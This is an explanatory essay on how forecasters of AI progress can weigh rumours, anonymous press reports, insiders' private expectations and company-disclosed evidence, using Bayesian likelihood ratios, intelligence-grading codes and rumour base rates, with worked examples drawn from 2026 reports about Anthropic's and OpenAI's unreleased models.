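# Weighing rumours, leaks and insiders' private views in forecasts of AI progress

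## What informal and private signals are, and how a forecaster updates on them

AI forecasters put probabilities and dates on what AI systems will be able to do. They work mostly from public material, such as test scores, research papers and the release dates of models. But the companies that build the most advanced systems train and use them before releasing them, so their staff see the results first. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that people outside the leading companies find it hard to get a firm sense of how fast research is moving, because most of it happens inside those companies.

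Outsiders learn about progress inside AI companies in pieces, such as a rumour, a chief scientist's guess about next year, or the verdict of an evaluator who is not allowed to share the data. An informal signal is any rumour, leak, anonymous quotation, remark or reported mood that a forecaster cannot check directly. Private evidence is data or observations that only people with access, usually company staff, have seen. Both are informative, but a forecaster who takes them at face value will end up believing whatever the companies' staff believe or want others to believe.

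### What the forecasts are about

A benchmark score is the simplest thing to forecast. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so a forecaster can predict the best model's score on some date and check it later. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable and that models soon reach the top scores on each one, so forecasters can't use them to plot a long trend.

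METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the time horizon to get round this. Its researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. They measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The model itself may take far less time to do the task.

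A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR initially gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. A rumour that a company's internal model (one it has trained and uses but not released) "can do five-hour tasks" could therefore describe a large advance or hardly any if it omits the success rate.

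AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI development proceeds because AI systems help with it. A value of 1 means no speedup, and a value of 2 means a company does in six months what would otherwise have taken a year. It is easy to confuse with quantities that are simpler to count, such as the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He points out that this doesn't make research eight times faster, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and an assistant makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the old time, a speedup of about 1.8. Kwa's own models start from code merged rather than time saved, and they assume that today's lines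 of code are as good as the old ones. All of them put the gain in a researcher's output above 2, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, uses a more demanding measure called "serial labor acceleration". In its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a value of 4 means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having technical staff who, without AI, got four hours' work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. This still measures only people's labour. Training runs also take time and computing power, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that faster individuals do not make a company equally faster. A remark about "a 4x speedup" may therefore refer to writing code, a researcher's whole output or the progress of the models, and each has different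 consequences for a forecast.

Other forecasts put a date on some level of automation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones, including the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would keep using for coding even if that meant dismissing its human programmers. Such a forecast spreads probability over many years, but people who pass it on tend to keep one number. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several newspapers compared its earlier most likely year with a later median, the date by which it gives an even chance, as though the two were the same statistic. A second-hand report that "people there think 2027" also fails to specify which statistic 2027 is, and there is usually no published table to check it against.

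Lastly, a forecaster may want to know whether a company already has a given capability. This is a fact about the present that somebody knows, so a rumour from the right person could largely settle it. The answer also helps with the other forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that a chart of released models alone could look like steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

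### Five kinds of signal

The signals that bear on such claims fall into five kinds:

- A rumour reaches the forecaster without a speaker who answers for it. In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a well-connected outsider mentions researchers who now and then volunteer what look like leaks of proprietary information; once a listener repeats such a remark to others, it is a rumour.
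- In an anonymous press report, a journalist knows who the sources are and the reader does not. Axios's account of staff divided over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, which Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* retells, rests on more than two dozen unnamed people.
- A private expectation is what a person with access believes will happen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, could come "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.
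- Private evidence sometimes comes with a voucher from someone who has seen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives conclusions from internal data, most of the most informative of which Anthropic redacted.
- A company can also make private evidence public, as OpenAI did with its internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

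A forecaster can sort these signals by asking whether the speaker saw the evidence, whether anyone can check it, and whether the speaker lost or risked anything by speaking. The usual answers are below, though individual cases can differ.

| Signal | Did the speaker see the evidence? | Can anyone check it? | Did speaking cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Usually unknown | Rarely | Little, for those who repeat it |
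| Anonymous press report | Some sources did; readers cannot tell which | The reporter, in part | Sources may risk their jobs, the outlet its reputation |
| Private expectation | Often, but it is unclear what they saw | Only once the date arrives | Usually little |
| Private evidence, vouched for | Yes | The person with access; readers cannot | The evaluator stakes a reputation |
| Private evidence, made public | Yes | In part | Competitors learn from it |

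The bottom row is marked "in part" because readers have OpenAI's perplexity figures but cannot run its unreleased models. The figures are also hard to compare with other companies' because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores also depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the scheme by which a model cuts text into pieces. Publication still helps a good deal, since outsiders can debate the figures themselves instead of whether they exist.

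Cost, meaning what a speaker loses by making a claim, is the easiest of the three to misjudge. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, so the disclosure had a downside for the company. But a loss supports a claim only if someone making the claim falsely would lose more, and showing rivals your true position hurts you when the figures are true. OpenAI's willingness to accept this harm suggests a serious motive for publishing, but confidence in the figures has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what the company would lose if somebody exposed them as wrong. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it, a description that fits many private expectations, including sincere ones.

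### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

A forecaster's prior is the probability they give a claim before considering a signal, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Take the claim that a certain company already has a model with some capability, and a forecaster who gives it 20%. The odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Now a rumour arrives that the model exists. The forecaster has to estimate how probable such a rumour would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Say 30% and 15%. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, here 2, and the rule is

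posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, which is 1 to 2, and the posterior is one in three, or 33%.

The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. In a month when people are gossiping about every company, the rumour might have a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false, which would make it almost worthless as evidence, however confidently people repeated it. The absence of a rumour is also evidence. With the original numbers, no rumour appears 70% of the time if the claim is true and 85% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 0.82, so a quiet month should lower the forecaster's estimate from 20% to about 17%. Forecasters who update on rumours but never on their absence will, over time, assign too high a probability to such claims.

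Forecasters often work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes addition. Two independent rumours, each with a ratio of 2, move the forecaster's odds from 1 to 4 (20%) to 1 to 1 (50%). If the second speaker is only repeating the first, the second rumour has a ratio of 1, and the forecast stays at the 33% it reached after the first.

The three sorting questions help a forecaster estimate this ratio. A speaker who never saw the evidence will tend to say the same thing whether or not the claim is true, which pulls the ratio towards 1. People are less likely to make a false claim if someone can check it or if making it would seriously harm them, so the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises. These questions don't give an exact number, but they make the forecaster state how often such signals turn out to be wrong, a step that is easy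 to skip when simply saying "I find this credible".

The same signal can also move two reasonable people by very different amounts. Suppose a report with a likelihood ratio of 5 supports the claim that progress at a company has clearly sped up. A reader who gave the claim 20% moves to 56%, while one who already gave it 90% moves to 98%. Something similar happened in November 2026, when METR published its assessment. By thezvi's account, it led many readers to expect faster progress, but he made only minor changes to his own expectations because he had made the major ones earlier. He thinks anyone who moved a long way had previously been mistaken, since the companies had been saying much the same in public for some time.

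That is too harsh as a general rule. Somebody at 20% who meets strong new evidence should move a long way, and discounting the companies' statements about themselves was not obviously a mistake, since the companies risked little by making them. His complaint does hold against readers who ignored the earlier statements without ever asking what likelihood ratio they deserved.

An improbable claim can still matter a great deal to a forecast. The Redwood Research post on Anthropic's staff calls it very unlikely that AI gives them a serial labor acceleration of 4, but its author would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. If a forecaster gave such a claim a 2% probability, a signal that tripled its odds would raise that to just under 6%. The forecast should then move by about 4% of the large difference the claim would make if true, which is a real shift but far smaller than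 the one that believing the claim would justify.

### What a private expectation contains

Insiders mostly offer conclusions rather than the evidence a forecaster needs to apply Bayes' rule. A private expectation is already a posterior, so it reflects the speaker's prior and way of reasoning as well as what he or she has seen.

Suppose two employees both say that some milestone has an 80% chance of happening next year. One started at 50%, and what she saw at work moved her odds from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The other was at 80% before he took the job and has seen nothing since to change his mind, so his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. An outsider at 20% should move to 50% on learning what the first employee saw, but stay at 20% on learning what the second saw. The outsider can't tell the two cases apart from the stated 80% alone.

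This matters more because there is reason to doubt that company staff have the same priors as everyone else. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, recalling his outlook in 2021, says he used to assume that people drawn to AI and AI safety tended towards short timelines from the start, either through bias or because such beliefs bring people into the field. If so, insiders may agree partly because of who joins the field. But an insider's judgement can still be useful in itself. Someone who has watched a dozen training runs may interpret an ambiguous result better than an outsider with the same chart, so a forecaster who ignores insiders because their reasoning comes bundled with their evidence would lose useful information.

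Where possible, a forecaster can separate what an insider has measured or modelled from the insider's own judgement. Pachocki's post gives measured log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also gives his expectation that more capabilities will appear as models reach 0.68 to 0.7, though he admits that OpenAI does not know which. A reader can accept the measurements and still think he is wrong about what comes next. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo go further and publish their model's output beside their overall view. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

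Insiders' ordinary remarks come with no such breakdown, and even a careful speaker may be unable to supply one. Lifland's median for AI at that expert level moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, though he thinks it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. He may have seen something there that justified the whole change, or he may have absorbed some of it from his new colleagues, so an outsider who counted the full two years as inside evidence would be guessing.

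## How much company insiders know before everyone else

Whether inside evidence could justify a change of mind like Kokotajlo's depends on how much company staff know that others don't, and for how long. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates how much this information is worth to him. He compares taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and getting the private information its employees normally get, with having a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now, rumours included. He says that if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well, he would value the two equally when *n* is 2.5.

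This is one person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. The median view among the company staff he asked was similar, though he would like somebody to run a proper survey. Their agreement supports his guess less than it seems to, because insiders can misjudge what outsiders know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about one of its main training methods, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it. Because he talks to company researchers all the time and hears gossip early, the gap is probably wider than 2.5 months for somebody who relies on published papers.

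### What the 2.5 months consist of

Shlegeris bases his figure on three areas of knowledge, and he thinks employees have the largest advantage in safety work. They know how their company trains a model to behave well, which problems keep turning up and how colleagues react to them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks very little about it is public, but a commenter on the copy of his post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, disagrees because OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about it.

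He gives less weight to early knowledge of what models can do, and the least to knowledge of algorithms and model design. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, aren't far behind the leading ones and already reveal much about how companies train them.

A forecaster of AI progress would weigh these differently. Details of character training could be vital to a safety researcher but have almost no bearing on when a model will manage a week-long task. An algorithmic secret could matter a lot. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, and Shlegeris says they would have helped in predicting progress. His figure of 2.5 months is therefore only a loose guide to how far ahead insiders are in forecasting.

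Some past leads were much longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and until then outsiders did not know how much more intelligent the new model was. The work behind o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, existed by November 2023 under the name Q* and stayed secret until OpenAI released o1 about ten months later, in September 2024. Anyone extrapolating from public models in the meantime was missing a new way of improving them.

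Shlegeris thinks competition has since made such delays rare. A company can also tell the public about a model without releasing it. When he wrote, Anthropic had not released Mythos and did not plan to, but it had published evaluation results a month after it began using the model internally.

Access doesn't guarantee foresight either. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected. Employees of American AI companies were also surprised, because the secrets that would have warned them belonged to a rival.

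Companies also compartmentalise what they know. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive, which still leaves much that the employee doesn't know. Staff rely on gossip for news of other companies, and some companies follow it closely. A rumour too vague to identify the people involved was enough for OpenAI to start a large project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it began on 1 September 2026 and only later connected the rumour with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster. Its agents, running on an unreleased model, reached what OpenAI calls a resolution about 88 hours after it launched the first of them.

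### What a head start is worth in a forecast

A forecaster can convert the 2.5 months into more useful units. If time horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, a head start of 2.5 months multiplies the horizon by 2^(2.5/4), or about 1.5. A company whose best public model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would then have an internal one with a horizon of about seven and a half hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. There, 2.5 months is worth about 3 points. The same arithmetic works for other leads:

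| Head start | Time horizon longer by a factor of | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2.5 months | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 8 to 9 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 12 |

The last two rows match the delays for GPT-4 and o1, but they show how much progress such delays would hide at the recent pace. The actual delays may have hidden more or less. The conversion also treats the whole 2.5 months as a lead in capabilities. Shlegeris thinks most of the benefit lies in safety work, so on his account the capabilities lead should be smaller.

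Insiders are supposed to get news ten or eleven weeks before everyone else. A forecaster who predicts dates can roughly estimate how much that news should matter by checking how far her own median has usually moved over that length of time. If it typically moves by three months, inside information should typically move it by about three months too. If an insider's median is five years earlier than hers, inside information probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

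Shlegeris warns that a two-month head start will amount to more progress as AI development speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, the company now makes about as much progress in ten weeks as it used to make in twenty.

### Models held back in 2026

Shlegeris expected the insiders' lead to shrink at first. He thought it would grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI systems were speeding up its research, and therefore felt less pressure to release its models. He also thought gossip might become scarce.

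The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR described under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Model 2 was three to four months old and still internal. That delay was shorter than GPT-4's, but it had not yet ended. Forecasters want to know how long the public waits for any equally good model, which is a slightly different quantity.

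Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that having GPT-6 Astra before its general release had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence that the leading companies are "basically living in the future". But Sottiaux was praising his employer's new product, and he was describing the benefit of using a model, which Shlegeris leaves out of his estimate. The six months therefore can't be added to Shlegeris's 2.5 or compared directly with it.

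The Axios report of divided staff, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), came out later in November and concerned the two companies' unreleased models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which retells her report, describes these models as far more capable than the public ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The three articles count as one source because they all rest on the Axios reporting, and "far more capable" is hard to convert into a lead in months.

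Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists two launches under 19 November alone, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An internal model's age overstates its lead if a newer public model has caught up.

Shlegeris's prediction was about half right. Companies did hold models back for longer, but at least two did so at the same time, while he had imagined a single leader under little threat from rivals. Gossip also continued. People who knew of the internal debates talked to Axios, and Anthropic gave METR enough access for outsiders to learn that the internal models existed and to see some of their benchmark scores.

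One case gives fairly clear dates for how long information, as opposed to models, took to reach the public. Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup that AI gave its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public learned of the difference from METR in November, about three months later. The news changed little for readers who had taken the August wording to mean "nearly 2", but those who had taken it to mean 1.3 had been underestimating the speedup considerably until then.

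A lag of three to four months seems a better working figure than 2.5 months for Anthropic's best models in late 2026, though 2.5 months still looks reasonable for news about those models.

Regulation could change how much insiders know before everyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to also require that the public has had the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it this way. Otherwise, a company could keep the model secret throughout the waiting period.

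### The Riemann proof

The most striking sign of unreleased capability came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes rumour, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero and, through that, how the prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude.

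The proof has passed every check currently available. Alpöge wrote it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the argument, but neither fact casts doubt on the proof's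 correctness.

Outside forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved were badly wrong. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution around 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days earlier.

Insiders may not have been much better placed than outsiders to predict the proof until shortly before it was announced. In the summer, an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) made this public on 10 August and added that the company did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Other techniques might have, but Alpöge's timeline of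 the successful attempt begins only on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that on the Sunday before the Friday announcement, he messaged Amodei about going public.

An outsider with Shlegeris's crystal ball would have known from early September that the proof was coming. Nobody at Anthropic could have known then, because the work had not begun. Staff can have had at most about six weeks' notice, and most of them probably had much less. But their earlier experience of the model might have led them to give a proof better odds than the Metaculus forecast.

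The proof is also a poor measure of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude he used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies give their AI systems something like 10,000 times the computing power the public uses, so they can do far more even with the same model. Alpöge also contributed ideas and says he steered Claude to a promising approach before it outpaced him. The proof should therefore change forecasts of what the next public Claude will do for an ordinary subscriber much less than forecasts of what Anthropic can achieve with the model, the computing power and the mathematician together.

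## How far one unverified report should move a forecast

Forecasters seldom write down how much a rumour changed their numbers, but one reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification did in a LessWrong comment. During 2025 the commenter came across rumours of continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. The rumours, together with AI systems' gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, raised the commenter's probability that an AI company could find a market of around $1 trillion a year within three to ten years. A company with that much revenue could pay for much larger training systems in the early 2030s. The commenter's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) stayed around 2032–2033, moving perhaps a year earlier, and the Olympiad results account for part of that shift.

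This is a sensible way to handle a rumour. The commenter worked out how it would change money first, then computing power, and then the predicted date, by which point little of the effect remained.

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly under 30%. He explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that new public models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, that AI systems had done months of useful programming in his own experiments, and that he knew of results METR and Epoch AI had not yet published. He lists no rumours among his reasons, but he doesn't say that he refuses to count them, and he may have heard none worth listing.

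Everything that moved Greenblatt's forecast adds up to a likelihood ratio of slightly more than 2. A forecaster who would give an anonymous post the same weight on the same question should be able to explain why that one post is as strong as all of Greenblatt's evidence combined.

### When the source may not know

The earlier example assumed how probable the rumour was if the claim was true and if it was false. A forecaster can estimate those two probabilities from guesses about the source.

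Suppose somebody posts that a company has a model with a certain capability. Call the chance that this person has real access *a*. A person with access would post this with probability s₁ if the claim is true and s₀ if it is false, since even insiders misread results or exaggerate. A person without access would post it with probability *b* in either case, because the truth has no way of influencing what they write. Then

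P(report if true) = a·s₁ + (1 − a)·b

P(report if false) = a·s₀ + (1 − a)·b

and the likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second.

This example uses illustrative values of s₁ = 0.8, s₀ = 0.1 and b = 0.4, with a prior of 20%. If the source has a 50% chance of having access, the likelihood ratio is (0.4 + 0.2)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 2.4, and the forecaster should move to 37.5%. If the source certainly has access, the ratio is 8 and the forecaster should move to 67%.

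| Chance that the source has access | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 37.5% |
| 75% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 100% | 8.0 | 67% |

A small doubt about whether a source has access makes a report much weaker evidence. Lowering the probability of access from 100% to 75% halves the likelihood ratio, because people who know nothing then produce more than half of the false reports.

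The other number that matters is *b*, the chance that an uninformed person would say the same thing. It depends mostly on how easy the claim is to guess. With an even chance of access, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.05 raises the ratio from 2.4 to 5.7 and the posterior to 59%. Raising it to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 1.8 and the posterior to 31%. Rumours about release dates are at the high end of this range, because when many people are guessing, somebody will name the right day without knowing anything. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee's post about Codex set off guesses about when Astra would arrive, some of them based on numerology.

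The report should also change the forecaster's opinion of the source. In the example, a person with access would make the claim 24% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), while a person without access would make it 40% of the time. If the forecaster initially gave the source a 50% chance of having access, that chance falls to 37.5% after the report. It equals the posterior for the claim only by coincidence. A surprising claim makes it more likely that the source is guessing, unless a guesser would rarely have made that particular claim.

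The formula assumes that the chance of access is the same whether or not the claim is true. This assumption could fail if there is a real breakthrough, because more staff than usual may want to talk. A report would then be stronger evidence than the formula implies.

### Rating the source and the content separately

Intelligence analysts have dealt with this problem since around the Second World War, when Britain's Naval Intelligence Division devised what people now call the Admiralty code. NATO members still use it. An analyst gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the content. A source that has always been reliable gets an A, and a source with too little history to judge gets an F. Content that other information confirms gets a 1.

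The rules reproduced by ETURWG, a working group on how to represent uncertainty, require analysts to grade a source's reliability (a letter) and an item's credibility (a number) independently. An analyst can therefore rate an item improbable even when its source is usually reliable. A credibility grade of 5 means that the item contradicts earlier reports or clashes badly with how the target normally behaves, while a 6 means that it cannot be compared with anything known.

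Many rumours about AI deserve a 6. For example, there may be no established pattern against which to check a claim that a company has found a new training method. A 6 means that the content doesn't help the forecaster judge whether the claim is true, which leaves only a prior and the source's reliability. It doesn't mean the claim has a 50% chance of being true.

The code is a good first step, mainly because it stops people from believing an implausible story just because it comes from a familiar name. But forecasters need more than the code, which has no rule for turning "B5" into a probability. The calculation above also shows that the two ratings eventually have to affect each other, since implausible content is a reason to doubt that the source knows anything.

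The letter also depends on a track record, and AI leakers often lack one that anyone can check. In September 2023 an account called Jimmy Apples spread the rumour that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Jorterder (2023), in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, examined the account's history and concluded that its owner was a credible insider. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the owner deletes old posts every few months, so readers must rely on other people's copies. The commenter also doubted one of the supposed successes, a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

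An account that deletes its wrong predictions has no usable track record, because anyone can name a different release month each week and leave up only the one that turns out right. Such an account should get an F, however many followers remember its correct predictions.

The same rumour came back sixteen months later. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that a claim that OpenAI had secretly built AGI went viral on X. Altman, the company's chief executive, denied it, as he had denied the 2023 version, and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". His denials aren't conclusive, since he might have denied a true rumour too. But the rumour's return suggests that *b* is high for "OpenAI secretly has AGI", so a third appearance should move a forecaster very little unless it includes a detail that a fan would be unlikely to invent.

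### How often rumours turn out to be true

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy rate for rumours about AI progress. The nearest substitutes come from consumer technology and finance.

In 2011 Shawn King's website Stupid Apple Rumors followed iPhone stories on 130 websites for two and a half months. *Of 74 iPhone rumors posted since July 24, 78% were bogus* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) reports that King identified 74 distinct rumours, of which 16 were true. Three sites started 46 of them and got only 7 right. The other sources did better, but still got less than a third right (9 of 28).

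Individual leakers can have much better records. After Apple's event in March 2022, AppleTrack, a site that scores Apple leakers, gave the journalist Mark Gurman 86.4%, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo 72.5% and the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes 62.5%. A leaderboard that EugW copied in *Apple rumour source leaderboard* runs from 95% to 39%, with the news site The Information at 90% and the Wall Street Journal at 76.7%. But one event moved the site MyDrivers from 44.4% to 61.1%, which suggests its score rested on few predictions, and a leaker can keep a high score by making only safe predictions. Still, the scores vary enough that a forecaster should care a great deal about who started a rumour.

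The best study of rumour accuracy concerns company mergers. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) traced 501 merger rumours from 2000–2011 to the first article to report each one, and checked whether anyone made an official bid for the company within a year. Someone did in 167 cases, or a third. This may understate how often the journalists were right, because some companies could have held real talks that failed before any announcement.

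How far a rumour should move a forecast depends on how much more often such rumours come true than readers would have expected anyway. A merger rumour can therefore be strong evidence even if most merger rumours are wrong. Suppose 4% of comparable companies receive a bid in an ordinary year, but a third of those rumoured to be targets do. The odds of a bid are then 1 to 24 without a rumour and 1 to 2 with one, so the rumour has a likelihood ratio of 12, even though the merger still probably won't happen. A leaker who is right 86% of the time can provide much weaker evidence. If informed readers already consider the leaker's claims 80% likely, each claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

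Ahern and Sosyura also found that rumours were more likely to come true if the article named a price, discussed possible bidders or described talks as advanced. They were less likely to come true if the writer relied on words such as "maybe" and "appears". Older journalists and specialists in the industry were more accurate. This fits the formula, since an uninformed source is less likely to name a specific price, and an experienced reporter is better at telling who has access.

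A rumour's popularity does not make up for a lack of this kind of detail. In a study by Susan Shu and colleagues of more than 300 merger rumours that surfaced on Twitter between 2009 and 2014, heavily tweeted rumours were no more likely to come true than others, according to Boston College.

These findings give some guidance on AI rumours, though the percentages probably don't transfer. After a year it is clear whether a bid has arrived, but a rumour that a model is "insane" may never become clearly true or false. Someone could start a proper record of AI rumours by saving each one on the day it appears, writing down what would count as true, and including those that people later forget.

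### Why published reports are a biased sample

Readers see only the reports that somebody chose to publish, and some of that selection makes the reports more reliable. In *Seven Tech Rumors You Didn't Read About this Year*, Lessin describes rumours that reporters at The Information investigated and then dropped because they were untrue or impossible to confirm. A story that survives such checks deserves a higher likelihood ratio than the same story posted by an anonymous account.

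But editors also want stories that people will read. Ahern and Sosyura found that newspapers favoured rumours about large, well-known companies, which were significantly less likely to come true. Investors didn't fully allow for this. The average rumoured target's share price jumped when the story appeared, then fell back 1.4% over the next ten days. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the most newsworthy companies, so rumours about them probably deserve a similar discount.

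A story can be much weaker evidence if the reporter searched for someone to tell it. Suppose a reporter can reach 30 insiders, and each would independently tell a certain striking story with probability 20% if it is true and 5% if it is false. Hearing it from one insider picked at random gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A reporter who keeps calling insiders until one tells the story will almost certainly get it if it is true, but will also get it 79% of the time if it is false. For a reader who learns only that an insider told this reporter the story, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3.

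Reporters don't usually work this way, and one who hears the story from 20 of the 30 has excellent evidence. Readers can struggle to judge this, because articles often give the number of people who told the story but not the number who told a different one.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026, about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, is much better evidence than an anonymous post, though her two dozen or more sources may not all be independent of one another. Some of what she reports comes from people outside the two companies, so readers can't tell how many of her sources are employees.

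A forecaster should give separate likelihood ratios to the article's claims about what the models can do, whether the companies can control them, and what staff think, because the evidence for each is different.

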